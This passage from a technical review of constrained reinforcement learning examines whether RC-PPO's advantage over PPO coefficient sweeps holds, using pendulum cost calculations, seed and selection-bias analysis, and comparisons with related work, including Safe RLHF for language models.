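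If the results are costs of individual trajectories, using the interquartile mean instead of the mean can reverse a ranking. A policy that costs 20 in 80 per cent of runs and 200 in the rest has a mean cost of 56 but an interquartile mean of 20. For a policy that always costs 30, both measures are 30. With equal reach rates, PPO should prefer the steady policy because its mean cost is lower, but the erratic one would dominate it on a plot of interquartile means, which makes the domination test invalid in this case.

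With interquartile means, the hull also no longer shows what a mixture of policies would achieve. Suppose the policies at (5, 0.5) and (25, 1) each have a constant cost across runs, and a user picks the first 80 per cent of the time and the second otherwise. The mixture has a reach rate of 0.6 and a mean cost of 9, but its interquartile mean is 5. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interquartile means only across summaries of separate training runs. It also reports the share of safe episodes and the largest violation in any episode, so rare but severe violations remain visible.

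Another mismatch arises when a policy samples its actions in training but takes the most likely action in testing, as in RC-PPO. The pendulum's energy cost is $8u^2$ for torque $u$, so random variation in the torque raises the expected cost. If the torque has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, the expected cost per step is about $8(0.25 + 0.09) = 2.72$, while a fixed torque of 0.5 costs 2. (This ignores the torque limit and the free range below 0.1.) Comparing one method's most likely actions with another's sampled actions could therefore show a reduction in cost of about a quarter that is unrelated to the objective. In the experiments of So and colleagues, the training bonus for random behaviour declines to zero, which should make the difference smaller.

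Removing the randomness is not always an improvement. In Szepesvári's two-state problem, always taking the constrained optimum's more likely action halves the objective.

### Seeds and lucky runs

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how many training seeds a comparison in safe reinforcement learning needs. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent either side of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Beyond five seeds, the interval narrowed only slightly. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30 per cent with 20 seeds, because training sometimes failed altogether. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

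More test episodes make the measured reach rate more precise, but they cannot make up for too few training seeds. If a policy succeeds in 100 out of 100 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Two policies with a measured reach rate of 1 may therefore differ in reliability, and the one with the lower cost may appear to dominate the other when it actually reaches the goal less often.

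A large sweep is also more likely to include a policy that looks good by chance. Suppose that a grid contains 75 policies that always arrive and have a true average cost of 40, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The lowest measured cost will be about 28 on average. Deleting dominated points makes this bias worse because it keeps the policies with the most favourable errors. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs per setting. When a sweep is compared with a single rival policy, the bias favours the sweep, so the evidence for the rival is stronger if it still wins.

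The remedy is to use one set of results for selection and report another. New test episodes are enough when selecting a trained network, but selecting a coefficient setting requires training again with new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the best tuned settings did more than four times worse on new seeds.

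When retraining would take too much compute, resampling can at least show how large the problem is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests about ten runs per setting. The experimenter repeatedly draws ten of these runs with replacement for each setting, averages them and records the best average across settings. For a front, she could rebuild the whole staircase from each round of draws and count how often the rival's point stays above it.

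### Equal chances to do well

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats tuning as part of a method and recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical settings. As a minimum standard, Patterson and colleagues call for trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. They also recommend giving competing algorithms a small advantage, because inventors know their own algorithm far better than the others. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gave a competing method such an advantage by searching for settings for that method only.

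Settings other than reward coefficients also matter. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot pushes a block to a goal. Lowering PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three constrained versions of PPO from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs stayed close to the limit. This change moved them from behind a competing algorithm, FOCOPS, to ahead of it. A grid that tries hundreds of reward coefficients with a single poor clipping value could miss an improvement of that size at every coefficient.

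Constrained methods likewise need a fair range of cost limits. So and colleagues set the limits at one tenth, one third and all of RC-PPO's average cost. If that cost is close to the lowest possible, probably no policy can always reach the goal within the two smaller limits. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model for each limit when an algorithm's training depends on the limit, and compares the algorithms across all the limits.

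Training time is harder to equalise. If each of 75 runs in a sweep gets as many simulated steps as one run of RC-PPO, every policy has had the same chance to learn, but the sweep has used 75 times the computation. Giving each run equal steps tests whether a sweep can match a constrained method at all, while a comparison at equal total computation is more useful to an engineer choosing between them on a fixed budget.

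### A protocol

An experimenter could put these precautions into practice as follows:

1. Before training, decide how to count the cost of failed runs, whether random mixtures are acceptable, and which reference point to use for hypervolume.
2. Give every goal the same bonus, and vary each independent trade-off in the reward along with the learning algorithm's own settings. If the best result is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
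3. Give each method the same number of settings and the same number of steps per run, and state the total computation.
4. Train each setting with at least five seeds, and preferably ten. Select policies on one set of test episodes and report their scores on at least 1,000 new ones.
5. Test every policy with both sampled and most likely actions. Report its reach rate, its mean cost over all runs, and its mean cost on starts from which the policies under comparison all succeed.
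6. Draw the pooled staircase and the median attainment surface, and add the hull if mixtures are acceptable.
7. Where a new policy falls in a gap above the hull, train with coefficients between the neighbouring ones. Where it dominates a swept policy, compare the two on the swept policy's training reward.

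## The grid search of PPO coefficients against RC-PPO

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO against nine baselines on six simulated tasks. They ran ordinary PPO with only two reward coefficients, so its high costs could have resulted from those two choices. To check this, they swept 75 coefficient settings, and RC-PPO still lay outside the front that PPO produced.

### Six tasks and nine baselines

The pendulum is the only task without an unsafe set. The other five are:

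| Task | Goal | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Hopper | A one-legged robot brings its head to a point 2 units along | A barrier at head height, halfway there |
| Safety HalfCheetah | A two-legged runner brings its head to a point 5 units along | A low obstacle halfway there, which both feet must clear |
| PointGoal | A small robot drives to a marked disc | Hazard zones on the floor |
| WindField | A quadrotor flies to the centre of a windy city | Buildings |
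| FixedWing | A simulated F-16 flies east to a narrow band of airspace | An unsafe set taken from earlier work |

In PointGoal, the robot may start inside a hazard zone. Such a run is unsafe from its first step, so no method can have a reach rate of 1 in this environment.

Two printed formulas don't match the text, so the code is a better basis for repeating the experiments. The distance function for HalfCheetah measures how far the head is from (2, 1.4), which is roughly the Hopper's goal, but the stated goal is at (5, 0). The cost formula for WindField omits the constant power draw that the discussion of the results relies on.

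PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also learns from previously collected data, each ran with the coefficient fixed at 0.1 and at 10. CPPO, the PID Lagrangian method, ran with three cost limits: one tenth, one third and all of RC-PPO's average cost. RESPO did best with the middle limit, so only that version appears in the results. The ninth baseline, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learns to reach goals and ignores cost.

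In the first round, the baselines received a reward only at the goal. Their reach rates were very low on every task, and RC-PPO's were the highest. This is weak evidence for RC-PPO's treatment of cost, because RC-PPO learned from a function $g$ that measures the distance to the goal, while the baselines had to find the goal by chance.

In the second, fairer round, So and colleagues retrained the baselines with a distance-based shaping term, or in PointGoal with the benchmark's own distance reward. RC-PPO now roughly matched the best baselines on reach rate at a lower cost. The baselines with the strongest pressure on cost (PPO and SAC with a coefficient of 10, and CPPO with the smallest limit) still often failed to reach the goal. CRL handled the simpler tasks but used a lot of energy. The main result is a cost up to 57 per cent lower than that of existing methods.

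### The pendulum in numbers

So and colleagues give exact figures for the pendulum, together with a test in which they added uniform random noise to each policy's output:

| Method | Reach rate | Cost | Cost, small noise | Cost, large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 1.00 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 1.00 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO, coefficient 0.1 | 1.00 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |
| SAC, coefficient 0.1 | 1.00 | 156.3 | 157.6 | 270.5 |
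| CPPO, full limit | 1.00 | 212.7 | 299.8 | 298.4 |
| CPPO, one third | 1.00 | 223.2 | 220.5 | 209.0 |
| CRL | 1.00 | 228.3 | 229.1 | 261.1 |
| CPPO, one tenth | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| PPO, coefficient 10 | 0.31 | – | – | – |
| SAC, coefficient 10 | 0.21 | – | – | – |

RC-PPO's cost is 62 per cent lower than RESPO's. The headline figure is 57 per cent, so it must come from another task or another way of averaging. PPO's low reach rate with a coefficient of 10 is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the penalty for a single step at full torque is larger than the arrival bonus.

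Without noise, RC-PPO's cost is 64 per cent lower than PPO's, but with large noise it is only 12 per cent lower. This is probably because a slow swing exposes the motor to noise for more steps, and the cost rises with the square of the torque.

CPPO's cost of 212.7 is odd because its most generous limit equalled RC-PPO's average cost, about 35 if the limit came from the same runs as the table. RC-PPO's policy meets that limit and always reaches the goal, so the constrained problem has a good solution. The limit applies to discounted cost, which gives less weight to energy used late in a run, but a cost of 212.7 spread evenly over a run would discount to 35 only if the run lasted about 600 steps. More likely, training failed to enforce the limit. So and colleagues list one set of controller gains for all six tasks, and better gains might have changed the outcome. CPPO's high cost on the pendulum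 is therefore poor evidence against cost limits in general.

### The sweep and its plot

The sweep used the reward with three coefficients introduced earlier: a bonus $R$ at the goal, a charge $P$ for every step spent elsewhere, and a weight $\beta$ on cost. The values were

$$R \in \{2, 20, 200, 2000, 20000\}, \quad P \in \{1, 10, 100, 1000, 10000\}, \quad \beta \in \{0.1, 1, 10\},$$

and every combination got its own training run. So and colleagues plotted PPO's front of reach rate against cost, with RC-PPO as a single point beyond it. They conclude that RC-PPO's advantage comes from a better formulation of the problem and not from badly chosen settings for the baselines.

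The claim that RC-PPO goes "beyond the front" holds at the reliable end of the front, where RC-PPO reaches the goal as often as the best swept policies and uses less energy. RC-PPO cannot dominate every swept policy, because a policy that leaves the pendulum's motor off uses no energy, and no policy that uses energy can dominate it.

The task in the grid search is almost certainly the pendulum, although neither the plot nor the description of the grid names it. The reward has no penalty for unsafe states, and the pendulum is the only task that doesn't need one. The main labels on the cost axis also run from 0 to 100, which suits a comparison between 35.3 and 97.7. If so, the sweep covers only one of the six tasks, and safety plays no part in that task. The sweep therefore doesn't test whether this method can balance arrival, energy and danger together, which would require another coefficient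 and several times as many runs.

The description also omits the number of training seeds. If each setting had one run, luck would mostly favour PPO, as explained earlier, so the omission does not by itself undermine RC-PPO's lead. But a setting that produces the slow swing in one run out of five could easily have failed to produce it in its only run.

### Few settings favour the slow swing

The grid search covers 75 settings but only 43 different rewards, because many of the settings are scaled copies of each other. Multiplying all three coefficients by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so $(2, 1, 0.1)$, $(20, 10, 1)$ and $(200, 100, 10)$ count as one reward.

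Discounting reduces the variety further. The only discount factor So and colleagues report for PPO is 0.99. As shown earlier, with this discount factor the best policy depends only on the ratio $(R + 100P)/\beta$, if the episode ends on arrival and has no time limit. This ratio ranges from about 10 to about 10 million over the grid.

The earlier pendulum illustration shows how little of this range is useful. It had a slow swing with a cost of 35 and a fast swing with a cost of 98 that takes 50 steps. With costs discounted as PPO discounts them, the 75 settings divide as follows:

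| Length of slow swing | Idling is best | Slow swing is best | Fast swing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3 | 6 | 66 |
| 200 steps | 6 | 2 | 67 |
| 300 or 400 steps | 8 | 0 | 67 |

The real swing is probably long, since So and colleagues describe RC-PPO's run as slower than the others and the time axis of their sample pendulum runs extends to 400 steps. In the illustration, once the slow swing takes more than about 218 steps, no positive coefficients make it the best of the three options at this discount factor, so searching a larger grid would not help.

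At the ratio of 200 used in the main comparison, the fast swing is better if the slow one takes more than about 112 steps, so PPO with a coefficient of 0.1 may have found a policy close to optimal for its reward. These thresholds are approximate because the step count of the fast swing is an assumption.

Removing the discount would help in only a few settings, because the smallest time penalty in the grid is 1, not 0. Without discounting, a slow swing of 200 steps beats the fast one only if $P < 0.42\beta$. Only $P = 1$ with $\beta = 10$ satisfies this, in five of the 75 settings. In those five, the bonus must also be large enough to make swinging better than idling.

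The lowest possible cost in this task depends on how long an episode may last, because torque below 0.1 newton metres incurs no cost. Lifting the rod from hanging to upright takes 10 joules in the standard simulation, which has no friction. A torque just under the threshold supplies about 0.1 joules per radian, so about 100 radians of well-timed swinging would get the rod to the top at zero cost. By a rough estimate, this would take 900 steps. The reported cost of 35.3 is therefore a good result for a given episode length, but not the minimum of the problem as written.

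### Other possible causes

Discounting and the time penalty make PPO's training objective differ from the plotted scores. PPO may also have failed to optimise that objective.

The printed reward for the sweep has no shaping term, and its penalty $P$ is the same everywhere outside the goal, so the reward does not indicate which states are closer to the goal. RC-PPO learns from $g = 100\theta^2$, which falls from 987 when the rod hangs down to nearly 0 at the top. RC-PPO's value also depends on the lowest $g$ reached during a run, so swinging back down to gather speed is penalised little.

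The comparison of two value functions by Pan and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough measure of how much a denser signal can matter. The largest gain was on the noisy Hopper task, where the denser version raised the reach rate from 0.32 to 0.94. But shaping cannot be the whole explanation on the pendulum, because PPO had a shaping term in the main comparison and always reached the top, yet still used 97.7.

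Random actions are another possible cause. PPO maximises the return of a policy that samples its torque, and this sampling adds energy use at every step. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the extra cost is roughly $8 \times 0.04 = 0.32$ per step, or 64 for the 200-step slow swing and 16 for the 50-step fast one. The slow swing then costs about 99 and the fast one about 114, so most of the saving is gone even before discounting. PPO can learn to sample less widely as the bonus for random behaviour declines, but it may have settled on a fast swing by then. RC-PPO also trains with sampled actions, but it switches to the most likely actions before choosing its budget.

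RC-PPO's policy also receives the remaining budget as an input and trains with many different budgets. For a pendulum with deterministic physics and no time limit, the best torque depends only on the angle and the speed, so PPO's network can represent the best policy without this input. Training with tight budgets may still help RC-PPO discover frugal behaviour. With a time limit, the budget could also help because it provides some information about how far the run has progressed.

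Very large coefficients may have damaged some of the runs. Fifteen of the 75 settings use $P = 10{,}000$, at which a policy that never reaches the goal accumulates a discounted penalty of one million. Unless the implementation rescales its rewards, a value network would have to learn values that large as well as the small differences in energy cost.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

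The test that takes the least compute is to run RC-PPO's policy under each of the 75 rewards and compare its discounted return with that of the policy PPO learned there, which requires no further training. A lower return for RC-PPO would suggest that the reward accounts for the difference between the two policies, and a higher one that PPO's training does. Based on the illustration, RC-PPO should have the lower return on most of the grid, because 66 or 67 of the settings favour the fast swing.

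The rescaled copies offer a second check on the existing results. PPO should find equally good policies at $(2, 1, 0.1)$, $(20, 10, 1)$ and $(200, 100, 10)$. If their costs differ by more than the variation between seeds, the optimiser is sensitive to scale and at least some of the runs did not reach the optimum. Testing every swept policy with its most likely actions would show how much of the energy used at test time goes into random torque.

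A new sweep should set $P$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 0.999 and include the shaping term. With these settings, a slow swing of 400 steps is the best option in the illustration when $R/\beta$ is between about 43 and 238. Three of the 15 original combinations of $R$ and $\beta$ already have a ratio of 200, which is within this range. Training took at most four hours per task on a machine with four graphics cards, so all 15 runs would take at most 60 hours, or 300 hours with five seeds.

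If PPO's cost then fell to around 35 at a reach rate of 1, the discount and the time charge would have caused the original gap, and a weighted reward would suffice for this task. If PPO still preferred the fast swing even though the slow one had the higher return, the next step would be to give PPO the remaining budget as an input and reward it for arriving within that budget. Success would suggest that the budget explains the gap, while failure would suggest that the cause is how RC-PPO computes values.

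Pan and colleagues report some evidence against raising the discount factor as a simple fix. They found that their baselines performed significantly worse with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, though they give no figures. A higher discount factor brings the training objective closer to the intended one, but the value network must then predict further ahead, which is harder to learn. Their PPO baseline had only one coefficient, so the result doesn't show whether a sweep at 0.999 would succeed.

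### RAPCPO on the same tasks

Pan and colleagues presented RAPCPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their experiments reuse five of the six tasks, leaving out WindField. They kept the pendulum, PointGoal and FixedWing deterministic and added 10 per cent Gaussian noise to the actions in Hopper and HalfCheetah. They also changed the PointGoal cost from half the squared action to three times the squared action, so costs on that task are not comparable between the two papers.

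With the same number of training iterations, RC-PPO reached the goal in 62.29 per cent of PointGoal runs and 73.98 per cent of FixedWing runs, while RAPCPO reached it in 78.49 and 88.67 per cent. RC-PPO was also unstable on the noisy tasks with equal training. Pan and colleagues therefore gave RC-PPO twice as many iterations as RAPCPO for their main plots on these four tasks. RC-PPO may need more training because it has to learn behaviour for a range of budgets.

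They also list average costs for successful runs, failed runs and all runs together. These three numbers reveal roughly how often each method succeeded. For RC-PPO on PointGoal the averages are 100.77, 131.77 and 108.34, which implies a success share of $(131.77 - 108.34)/(131.77 - 100.77) = 0.76$. For RAPCPO, the shares worked out in this way are within four percentage points of its reported reach rates. The next table gives the average cost of successful runs, with the implied success share in brackets:

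| Method | PointGoal | FixedWing | Hopper, noisy | HalfCheetah, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 58.2 (0.79) | 35.5 (0.89) | 42.1 (0.91) | 40.3 (0.78) |
| RC-PPO | 100.8 (0.76) | 54.1 (0.87) | 63.8 (0.92) | 66.4 (0.77) |
| RESPO | 124.5 (0.80) | 75.8 (0.92) | 72.3 (0.95) | 78.3 (0.84) |
| PPO, coefficient 0.1 | 224.4 (0.72) | 192.2 (0.82) | 102.3 (0.85) | 111.3 (0.75) |
| CPPO, limit on worst runs | 82.8 (0.45) | 43.3 (0.45) | 59.0 (0.52) | 46.9 (0.37) |
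| Sauté | 61.0 (0.39) | 36.2 (0.36) | 47.5 (0.43) | 42.0 (0.35) |

The RC-PPO row probably comes from the longer training, since its implied shares are well above the reach rates at equal iterations. The table gives no margins of error, and a gap of one or two points in the shares means little.

RC-PPO again beats PPO with a coefficient of 0.1, this time in another research group's experiments. The cost of its successful runs is between 38 and 72 per cent lower, and its implied success share is higher on all four tasks. This supports the main comparison of So and colleagues, although RC-PPO had the extra training.

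RAPCPO reduced the cost of successful runs by a further 34 to 42 per cent relative to RC-PPO, with a similar success rate. Two of these tasks are deterministic, the setting RC-PPO was designed for, so even there its policies had costs well above the lowest achievable. A policy that beats a PPO sweep may therefore still be far from the true front. The discount factor differs here too, with RAPCPO using 0.999 and the baselines 0.99.

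Pan and colleagues report that RAPCPO had higher reach rates than all baselines on the noisy tasks, but the cost averages imply that RESPO succeeded slightly more often on all four tasks, at about twice the cost. If those success rates are right, neither method is better on both success rate and cost. Sauté's successful runs had costs almost as low as RAPCPO's, but fewer than half of its runs succeeded.

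On the pendulum, RC-PPO and RAPCPO learned similar slow swings with similar costs. Because these two constrained methods are quite different, the behaviour is very unlikely to be a lucky result of one training run.

Pan and colleagues report PPO with a single coefficient rather than repeating the sweep, and they rely on So and colleagues for the claim that weighted rewards suit the problem badly. They swept their own parameter, the required probability $p$, on the noisy Hopper, with the results described earlier. The cost varied so widely across the values of $p$ that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale.

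That sweep traces a front for RAPCPO on a task with danger and noise, but there is no PPO front to compare it with. Training took at most an hour per task on one graphics card, so 75 PPO runs on the Hopper would have taken about three days.

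## What other experiments found about sweeps and constraints

The pendulum grid covers only one task, which involves no danger. Other researchers have compared fixed coefficients with constrained methods in video-game navigation, multi-robot control, legged walking and language-model training. The constrained method usually won, but the sweeps ranged from a single coefficient to 343 settings, and some of the wins have explanations largely unrelated to constraints.

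Early papers on constrained reinforcement learning often ran no sweep. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the papers introducing CPO and a successor, PCPO, used an unconstrained algorithm as their benchmark. The paper calls this comparison unfair and gives PPO a hand-set weight between reward and constraint, from 0.50 to 0.60 depending on the task.

### Adding requirements to a navigation task

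The largest sweep outside the RC-PPO papers is in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from work at the games company Ubisoft. Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a game character to walk to a goal under up to three requirements. It had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, and stay off lava and have energy left 99 per cent of the time each. Each requirement had its own penalty, with seven possible weights from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for each combination of weights, for 3 million steps, and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

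| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Roy and colleagues' constrained alternative adjusts one Lagrange multiplier per requirement. The designer states each limit as a share of time, which can be chosen without trial runs. With a single requirement, the method met the limit and solved the task, averaged over five seeds. With five requirements, it met all five but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Learning was faster still when that constraint's multiplier could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives credit for progress towards the goal.

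The plain Lagrangian method therefore failed on the hardest version too, and succeeded only once arrival was made a requirement. The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem requires arrival from the start.

The score of 0 out of 343 is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents with five requirements trained for 10 million steps, over three times as long as the agents in the grid. Neighbouring weights in the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, and a limit of 99 per cent leaves little room for error. Some good weights may lie between the grid points or need longer training. The requirements also apply to averages over time, so a random choice between two of the 343 agents might have met them.

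Very large weights can harm learning whether a designer or an algorithm sets them. Roy and colleagues gave their agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier grew so large during those steps that performance collapsed. Rescaling the weights to always add up to 1 prevented this.

A fixed penalty can show the same pattern. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested five penalty weights. The share of sustained feasible operation rose from 39.8 per cent at a weight of 100 to 79.7 per cent at 350, then fell to 49.2 per cent at 1,000. Since a higher penalty should never increase what it penalises, the fall suggests training failed at the highest weight, unless the feasibility score measures something other than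 the penalised quantity. All five runs used the same seed, so chance may also have affected the results.

### Robots that must not collide or fall

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) extends the budget idea to groups of robots. Its method, Def-MARL, trains policies that take a cost budget as input, and each robot looks for the smallest budget that its value function predicts to be safe. This is not an independent test of the approach, because So is also the first author of the RC-PPO paper.

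The Def-MARL paper compared its method with baselines that used fixed penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and with three Lagrangian baselines, on eight simulated tasks with three seeds and 32 starting conditions. The lowest weight generally gave low task cost but frequent violations, and the highest gave safe behaviour at high task cost. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had much lower task cost, with the same settings on every task. Two of the Lagrangian baselines used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for their multipliers, which hardly moved from their starting values, so the baselines were closer to five fixed weights and one adaptive one.

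In one task, three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, which Def-MARL's robots did. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the group left one robot behind, and with 0.5 it ignored the goals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty, which they argue changed the optimal behaviour. That explanation doesn't fit the second case well. A safe policy incurs no penalty at any weight, and Def-MARL's policy was safe for about 98 per cent of robots and had a lower cost. Even on the cost function with a weight of 0.5, it would probably have scored better than the policy that ignored the goals, which would mean the optimiser missed a better solution.

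Def-MARL also has a user-set safety margin. On one task, raising it from 0 to its maximum increased the safety rate from 93.4 to 100 per cent and the cost from 0.102 to 0.127. This is also a trade-off, but every setting gave a usable policy.

Fixed penalties did better on a walking robot. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped to walk forwards without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The limit applied throughout learning because they also wanted to train a real robot from scratch without it falling. They tuned every method by grid search and trained each more than ten times for 500 episodes.

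| Method | Tilt during learning | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3 violations in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | 0 violations in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| Lagrangian method | up to about 20 degrees | – |
| ROGER | 1 violation in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

CRPO is a constrained method that stops optimising the main reward whenever a penalty exceeds its tolerance. The tuned penalty matched CRPO and was far safer than the Lagrangian method, whose multiplier may have adjusted too late to prevent violations early in training.

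Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's method, ROGER, changes the weights within each stride. With a single tilt penalty, the weight on the penalty is the square of the ratio of estimated tilt to the tilt limit, and the weight on speed is 1 minus that. At half the limit the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and at the limit the weight on speed is zero. A sweep over constant weights cannot reproduce this rule. The robot walked twice as fast as with the fixed penalty, although the paper reports a gain of 50 per cent. But the fixed penalty had to keep even the earliest attempts safe, and the robot trained with it may not have reached its best speed in 500 episodes. The experiment shows that adaptive weights help a robot learn safely, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight whose optimum is a fast, upright gait.

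A comparison with a single badly chosen coefficient is even weaker evidence. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), mobile agents had to collect data and then move to their final positions. Over 30 trials, PPO needed an average of 18.1 steps with a Lagrangian penalty, 105.8 with one large penalty for failure, and 27.8 with no penalty. Since removing the penalty helped so much, a smaller one would probably have helped too.

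### Helpful and harmless language models

Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off between helpful answers and safe ones. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm. It maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

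*Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains a language model with a penalty weight that adapts during training. It compares the first round of this training with seven fixed weights $\nu$ (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) in the combined reward $r - \nu c$, where $r$ scores helpfulness and $c$ scores harmfulness. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers were more helpful, and how often more harmless, than those of the starting model. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the adaptive weight.

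The geometry of weighted sums does not easily explain this result. The usual training objective includes a term that keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, as in the formulation in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). If $\tau$ is the strength of that term and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the ideal chatbot for a fixed weight gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability proportional to

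$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \nu\, c(x,y)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Each weight has exactly one optimum, so the ties that cause problems for weighted sums in other settings cannot occur. The optimal solution to the constrained problem has the same formula, with $\nu$ equal to the right Lagrange multiplier. A fixed weight can therefore reproduce that solution, as long as some chatbot stays strictly within the limit.

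That leaves three explanations for the gap. The right weight may lie between those tested, adjusting the weight during training may produce a better policy than keeping it fixed, or GPT-4's judgements may differ from the learned scores. Training once with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would test the first two.

By contrast, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with the penalty on excess described earlier, which is fixed and applies only while expected cost exceeds the limit. It does so partly because the Lagrangian guarantee covers only an average over policies. Its theorem requires a penalty of at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$ to keep the violation below $\epsilon$, though its experiments use a moderate value.

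The actual weight of a reward or penalty in training can also differ from its coefficient. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up the rewards and penalties before this normalisation distorts their weights.

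Suppose that an agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava, and that no run in a group reaches the goal. The runs' scores then differ only in the lava penalty, $-\lambda C$. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, which is also proportional to $\lambda$, cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 discourages lava as strongly as a weight of 10. Someone sweeping $\lambda$ might see almost no change and conclude that the trade-off is insensitive to it. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each penalty separately before weighting them. They found that this made their Lagrangian method meet its constraints more reliably in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

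### What it costs to find the right coefficient

Ramirez and colleagues give the clearest figures on tuning, though these come from supervised learning. In the example mentioned earlier, it took seven runs to find a penalty weight that removed half of an image classifier's connections. The first two runs, with weights of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5 and 25.3 per cent of the connections active, and the last, with a weight of 0.221, left 50.5 per cent. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method reached the target in a single run.

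One run took about 8.2 minutes with a fixed penalty and 8.3 minutes with a constraint, so the search took roughly 57 minutes instead of 8. Stopping early would have done little harm in this example, because training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent at every penalty weight, including the one that removed three-quarters of the connections. An engineer who only needed to stay under the limit could have kept the second run.

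Accuracy did fall in their other example. A simple classifier had to separate 400 points into two classes while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100 as penalty weights, then the same values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier.

| | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Values that landed on 70 per cent | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
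| Nearest result that met the limit | 75 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Accuracy of that result | 74 per cent | 84 per cent |

The multiplier settled at 1.83. The nearest penalty weights in the sweep were 1, which gave a probability of 54 per cent, and 2.15, which gave 75 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a suitable weight between them. But they argue that a wide range of step sizes works, whereas the range of suitable weights is narrow and not known in advance.

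The range also moves when the units change, as the right multiplier does. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) confirmed this in a task where an agent explores while avoiding holes. When the cost per hole was smaller, the penalty needed a larger coefficient for similar results.

Constrained methods also have settings to tune, and some are just as sensitive to them. Tomilin and colleagues varied the safety settings of several algorithms, with three seeds each. A PPO-based version of Sauté was the most sensitive. With a budget discount of 0.95 it ignored the constraint, and with 0.999 it met the constraint but earned almost no reward or a negative one. FOCOPS was the least sensitive and gave similar rewards at nearly every setting. How much tuning a constrained method saves therefore depends on the method.

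Ramirez and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Fixed penalties are simple, fit existing training code, and often give acceptable results with moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this adds settings to tune. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data, although a penalty offers no better protection.

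They accept penalties for soft preferences, regularisers, one objective among several, and rough proxies with no natural threshold. They reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly for accountability, because anyone can see that a limit has moved from 0 to 2 per cent, while a lower penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. By this rule, the original reach-avoid problem is formulated correctly, but the cost-limited version given to most baselines is not.

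### Where weighted sums keep up

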